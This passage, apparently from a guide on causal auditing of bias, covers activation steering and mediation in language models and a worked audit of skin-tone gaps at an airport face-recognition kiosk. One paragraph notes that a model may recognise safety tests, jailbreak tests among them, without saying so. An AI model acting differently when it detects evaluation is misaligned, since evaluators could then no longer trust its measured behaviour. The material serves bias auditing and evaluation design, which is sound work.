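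These percentages measure the model's label, not behaviour that usually worries people, such as cheating or discrimination. The label could change without affecting how the model acts. An auditor could use the hiring prompts to test whether the two are linked. Suppose the gap between black and white candidates is 1 point with simple prompts and 9 points with realistic ones. The auditor steers the model towards "real use" on the simple prompts. If the gap rises to 7 points, the label accounts for 6 of the 8 extra points, which is its indirect effect. If the label changes but the gap stays at 1 point, something else about the realistic prompts is responsible.

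Both methods need a control. For rewriting, the auditor can have the same software rephrase the prompts but keep the signs of a test. For steering, the auditor can push the activations equally far in a random direction. If a control changes the behaviour as much as the original rewriting or steering did, the classification is probably not the reason for the change.

Developers often use a simpler check, which is to count how often a model states that it is being tested. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a new language model did this about as often on most of the safety tests as on prompts from ordinary use. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Comparing with ordinary prompts is sensible, but the report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

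### Copying one activation between two inputs

Steering pushes many activations at once. A finer method can test whether a single part of the network carries an effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced it by treating parts of a language model as mediators. Their example uses GPT-2, an early language model, and the words "he" and "she":

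1. Run the model on "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.
2. Run it on "The man said that". The probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The change in the ratio is the total effect.
3. Run "The nurse said that" again, but replace one activation with its value from the "man" run. The change from 0.14 is the indirect effect through that activation.
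4. Run "The man said that" with the same activation held at its "nurse" value. The change from 0.14 is now the direct effect, which goes through the rest of the network.

Vig and colleagues repeated this for many sentences and many parts of the network. In the small version of GPT-2, they also studied the 144 attention heads, which pass information between words. In one set of sentences, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. An untrained copy of the network showed almost no total effect, so the model must have learned the association in training.

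The total effect is not the amount of bias, though. "Man" is male by definition, so even a model with no stereotypes about nurses should expect "he" after "man". If such a model gave a ratio of 1 for "nurse" and 13.1 for "man", its total effect would still be large.

This method avoids most of the assumptions that made mediation analysis difficult at the passport gate. The auditor chooses both inputs, so nothing else can influence which one the model gets. The auditor also sets the activation directly, so no hidden confounder can link it to the output. The analysis at the gate involved a hypothetical result, the one for a woman with the makeup she would have worn as a man. The counterpart here is the output for "nurse" with the activation from "man", which a computer can calculate.

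However, an activation may carry more than one meaning. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with colleges, four open models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, over applicants linked to Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges also signal prestige. Their best evidence that race was involved is that moving the activations to the midpoint of the race direction reduced the gap. But they had built that direction largely from names. If names signal class, the direction may contain class as well, and the same intervention would then reduce a class preference too.

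Copying can also put the network into a state that no real text would produce, with one part set for "man" and the rest for "nurse". The output may then reflect that unusual state more than how the network normally works, just as a face matcher may respond oddly to an edited photograph unlike any in its training data. When Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender directions to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Even the midpoint version lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5%.

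An auditor can check for extra meanings by copying the activation between inputs that differ in class but not race and seeing whether the output still changes. To check for an unnatural state, the auditor can copy the activation between two sentences with the same meaning, which should barely change the output, and confirm that the altered model still does well on unrelated tasks.

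## Combining the methods in one audit

An auditor back at the airport will rarely have the time or access to use every method. The table compares five of them.

| Method | Question it answers | Access and data needed | Main assumption | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled photography | Does the gap change when the light, camera or pose changes? | Volunteers, the equipment, a matcher to run | Nothing else changes along with the condition | "Better light closed the gap, so the matcher is fine." |
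| Matched test sets | Does the gap remain when the groups look alike in one respect? | A large labelled collection, a matcher to run | Matching on the feature doesn't also change something else that matters | "The gap closed when we matched hair, so hair caused it." |
| Mediation analysis | How much of the gap passes through a feature? | Group, feature, confounders and result for every pair | No unrecorded cause affects both the feature and the errors | "Makeup explains 68%, so the other 32% is bias." |
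| Edited images | Does changing this feature change the score? | Photographs, editing software, a matcher to run | The edit changes only that feature and looks natural | "Sunglasses cause errors, so they cause the gap." |
| Retraining | Would different training data change the gap? | Training images, code and computing power, which usually only the developer has | The training sets differ only in their mix of groups | "Adding women closed the gap, so a shortage of women caused it." |

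Most of these false conclusions go one step beyond the question in the same row. A different method can often check that step.

### When agreement counts

Two methods can agree because both are right or because both have the same flaw. For example, darker-skinned travellers might mostly use an old terminal with dim lights and worn cameras. If nobody has recorded the condition of the cameras, a mediation analysis of the stored images and a comparison of images matched on brightness may both attribute errors caused by the cameras to the dim light. Photographing volunteers under two lamps at one kiosk avoids this mistake because the camera stays the same, although it can go wrong in other ways.

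*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining methods whose main biases are different and largely unrelated. The methods must address the same causal question, and researchers should state which way each is likely to err. Agreement is most convincing when the likely errors run in opposite directions. Several statistical adjustments of one dataset don't count as triangulation, because they all share its measurement errors and unrecorded confounders.

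One of their examples is the effect of lower blood pressure on heart disease. Clinical trials, long-term studies of volunteers and genetic comparisons all found that lower blood pressure reduced the risk. The likely biases should have exaggerated the effect in the trials and the long-term studies, yet the genetic comparisons found the largest effect. Lawlor and colleagues think this is because of the length of exposure. The trials lasted about 5 years on average and the long-term studies about 13, whereas people carry their genes for life.

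For a kiosk, the auditor could list the likely errors like this:

- **Volunteers under two lamps.** This may overstate the effect of light if the technician who fits the new lamp also cleans the lens.
- **Stored images matched on brightness.** This could err either way. Noisy brightness readings would hide part of the effect, and the worn cameras would inflate it.
- **Digitally darkened images.** These may understate the effect if darkening a good picture destroys less detail than real underexposure does.

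If the darkened images also produce a large gap, a clean lens can't be the whole explanation.

Published work, separate from the volunteer tests, offers some support for lighting as a cause. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) reports that selecting photographs by brightness reduced the gap in genuine scores between white and black women by about 30% to 58%. Overexposed pictures of white women seem to have been part of the problem, so the study is stronger evidence that lighting can create gaps than that dim light harms matches for dark skin.

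*True to Tone?* (2026) tested how accurately software reproduces skin tone when it turns photographs into virtual people. For the second-darkest of six skin types, the median error rose from about 4 under one lighting set-up to about 40 under another, but it hardly changed for the two lightest types. The same change in light can therefore affect different skin types very differently, though the study didn't test face recognition. The worst set-up was a frontal light, so an auditor shouldn't assume that pointing a lamp at the face will help.

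### Writing the plan first

An auditor who chooses the explanation after seeing the results can find one for almost any pattern. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods in advance and interpreting their results together. The international standard for measuring group gaps in biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795-10, also requires a written plan before the test. Under the standard, published by ISO/IEC (2024), the plan must include:

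- the groups, the error rates and the size of gap that matters
- how the tester will establish which group each person belongs to
- what the tester will vary, hold fixed or otherwise control
- the target sample size, and the accepted risks of finding a gap that isn't real and of missing one that is.

The standard recommends but does not require that the plan describe the statistical tests and the conclusions the tester hopes to draw. It gives no guidance on establishing causes, so an auditor who wants to explain a gap should add predictions to the plan.

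In this hypothetical audit, a kiosk compares travellers with their passport photos and rejects those with darker skin more often. The auditor has already checked the threshold and the labels, and plans two more tests. One runs a rival matcher on the same images, at a threshold that gives it the same overall FMR as the kiosk's matcher. The other runs the kiosk's own matcher on new photos of the same people, taken under different lighting.

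| Main cause of the gap | Rival matcher, same images | New lighting, same matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting that defeats both matchers | Gap stays | Gap shrinks |
| A weakness of the kiosk's matcher in any light | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| A weakness of the kiosk's matcher in poor light | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks |
| Something else, such as glasses, or a weakness both matchers have in any light | Gap stays | Gap stays |

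### How many people?

To compare two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with one attempt per person, the auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 sets its power at 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists.

If FNMR is 4.0% for darker-skinned users and 1.6% for lighter-skinned users, the auditor needs about 740 people per group to detect the gap. If better lighting reduces the darker-skinned group's rate to 2.5%, the gap shrinks from 2.4 to 0.9 percentage points, and detecting the remaining gap takes about 3,900 people per group, roughly five times as many.

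Detecting the *change* in the gap requires a separate sample-size calculation. Because the same people use the kiosk under both lights, the number needed depends on how many of them fail under both. It ranges from about 500 people per group, if the new light fixes some failures and causes no new ones, to about 3,300, if failures under the two lights are unrelated.

Few real tests are large enough to detect small gaps. According to Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), the US government tested its airport security checkpoints on more than 1,600 volunteers and found no significant variation by race or skin tone. A test with 800 people in each of two groups would very probably detect a gap between error rates of 4.0% and 1.6%, but would have only about a 25% chance of detecting one between 2.5% and 1.6%. MeriTalk reported a gap of around that smaller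 size in tests of US border technology, where matching succeeded for 98% of people with darker skin and more than 99% of people with lighter skin.

Comparing many groups at once makes the margins wider still. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, had 3,991 people try five products that compare a selfie with an identity card. They resampled the people 1,000 times and recorded the largest deviation in any group each time, to account for the number of groups. The resulting margins ranged from 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points. One product wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, and Fatima and colleagues called it equitable because every group's rate fell between 6% and 15%. Such a test could easily miss a gap as large as the kiosk's.

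### The kiosk audit

The auditor recruits 4,000 people with darker skin and 4,000 with lighter skin, using a colormeter and a cut-off fixed in advance. Everyone uses the kiosk once under each light, in random order. The threshold stays the same, and every volunteer gets a usable picture both times. The results are:

| Condition | FNMR, darker skin | FNMR, lighter skin | Gap in points (95% margin) |
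|---|---|---|---|
| Old lighting, kiosk's matcher | 4.0% | 1.6% | 2.4 (± 0.7) |
| Old lighting, rival matcher | 3.7% | 1.5% | 2.2 (± 0.7) |
| New lighting, kiosk's matcher | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.9 (± 0.6) |

The gap hardly changes with the rival matcher but shrinks by 1.5 points under the new light. This matches the first row of predictions, for the case where lighting is the main cause.

The margin of error on the 1.5-point reduction depends on how many volunteers failed under both lights. Among darker-skinned volunteers, 160 failed under the old light. Of these, 80 failed again under the new light, as did 20 who had passed before. Among lighter-skinned volunteers, 64 failed under each light, and 40 of them failed under both. These counts give a margin of about 0.6 points. Lighting accounts for about 63% of the original gap, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 85%.

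The auditor can conclude that replacing the old lights removes about 1.5 points of the 2.4-point gap on this system. The people and the matcher were the same in both conditions, and random order rules out practice and tiredness as explanations. A cleaner lens could still explain the change. Lawlor and colleagues recommend negative controls, which repeat a study with a supposed cause that should have no effect. Here, some volunteers could use the kiosk after the technician has fitted the new lamp but before anyone switches it on. If the gap still shrinks, something other than light is responsible.

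Several other conclusions would go too far:

- **"The matcher causes the remaining 0.9 points."** The new lamp may still be too weak for some faces, or more darker-skinned volunteers may have worn glasses. The test can't separate these possibilities.
- **"The matcher accounts for only 0.2 points."** The difference between the two matchers is well within the margin of error, and both may have the same weakness. A matcher that copes with poor light might have closed most of the gap under the old lamps, just as a modern detector found every face in another kiosk's pictures.
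- **"Lighting causes 63% of the gap in face recognition."** The figure applies to one kiosk, one pair of lamps and one sample of people. NIST warned when it released its 2019 study that general statements across algorithms are usually incorrect.
- **"The new lighting makes the system fair."** The audit measured only false non-matches. The auditor should also check each group's FMR, because brightness affects that too.

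With little extra work, the auditor can also run the rival matcher on the pictures already taken under the new light. If the rival's gap on these pictures is close to zero, replacing the matcher as well would probably remove most of the remaining 0.9 points.

### Testing the cause by its remedy

Tests with volunteers don't reproduce the conditions at an airport, where travellers are tired and carrying luggage. GAO's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that researchers had studied differences between groups much less in real settings than in laboratories. The airport can test the explanation in a real setting by installing the new lights at some of its kiosks and checking whether the errors fall as predicted.

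A working remedy isn't enough to confirm a cause. When tests exposed a problem with face capture at US checkpoints, the security agency added a manual photo step that takes two to three seconds, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. That step may help travellers whatever caused the problem. If the kiosk explanation is right, the effect should be more specific. Darker-skinned travellers' FNMR should fall by about 1.5 points, and lighter-skinned travellers' should barely change. The auditor should write down this prediction before the trial.

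The trial could work like this:

1. Choose 20 sites and draw lots to decide which ten get the new lights.
2. At each site, recruit 500 darker-skinned and 500 lighter-skinned travellers, and measure their skin with a colormeter.
3. Record whom the kiosk wrongly rejects, with staff confirming each person's identity.
4. Measure the brightness of the faces, to check that the new lights did their job.
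5. Compare the average gap at the ten sites with new lights and the ten without.

Estimating skin tone from the kiosk's pictures, instead of measuring it with the colormeter, would spoil the trial because brighter lights would make some darker-skinned people look lighter and move them into the other group. For this sort of reason, ISO/IEC advises against inferring a person's group from the image under test.

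*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* proposes adjusting the light until the brightness of facial skin falls between 160 and 205 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the paper's photographs, about 60% of white people's pictures met that target, but only 24% of black men's and 28% of black women's did. The range came from an analysis of false matches, so the auditor would have to check whether it also suits false non-matches.

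Travellers at one site share its windows, queues and staff, so the auditor should compare sites rather than treat all 20,000 people as independent. If the true gap varies between sites with a standard deviation of half a point, the margin of error on the difference between the two sets of sites is about 1 point. A more efficient design would switch the lights on and off on randomly chosen days at each site, so that each site is compared with itself.

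Suppose the average gap is 1.1 points at the sites with new lights and 2.3 at the others. The difference of 1.2 points, give or take 1.0, is compatible with the predicted 1.5 and supports the explanation, though it would also fit a much smaller effect. If both groups' error rates had fallen equally, the old light would have been causing errors but not the gap. If the gap had stayed the same, that would have been strong evidence against the explanation if the faces were well lit, but would have left it untested if the new lights had failed to brighten them.

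Before the airport announces that the gap has gone, it should decide how small a gap it could ignore, because a difference that isn't statistically significant won't be enough to support the claim. A NIST technical note on comparing instruments calls this range an indifference zone. To show that darker-skinned travellers' FNMR is no more than half a percentage point higher, the airport would need about 7,800 people per group, even if both true rates were 1.6%.

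### Reporting the result

ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires testers to report the experimental design, the intended use, the people tested, the gaps between groups, the policy for setting the threshold, and the handling of exceptions. They must also report how the test differed from real use. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. In January 2025, ISO and IEC registered a project to revise the standard, according to the ISO/IEC project listing.

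*Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), a proposed reporting guideline, also recommends reporting results with the threshold setting, the statistical uncertainty, and the numbers of people and comparisons. An auditor who makes a claim about causes should also publish the original predictions and every comparison, including those in which the gap didn't change.

The summary that most people will read can still be short. For this audit, it might be:

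> At the current threshold, the airport's kiosk wrongly rejected 4.0% of volunteers with darker skin and 1.6% of those with lighter skin (false non-matches), a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The old lighting accounts for about 1.5 points of that gap, or 63% (95% interval: roughly 40% to 85%). A trial at 20 sites found a similar fall of 1.2 points, with a margin of 1.0. We do not know what causes the remaining 0.9 points, or whether a different matcher would also have reduced the gap. These findings do not cover false matches or other systems.
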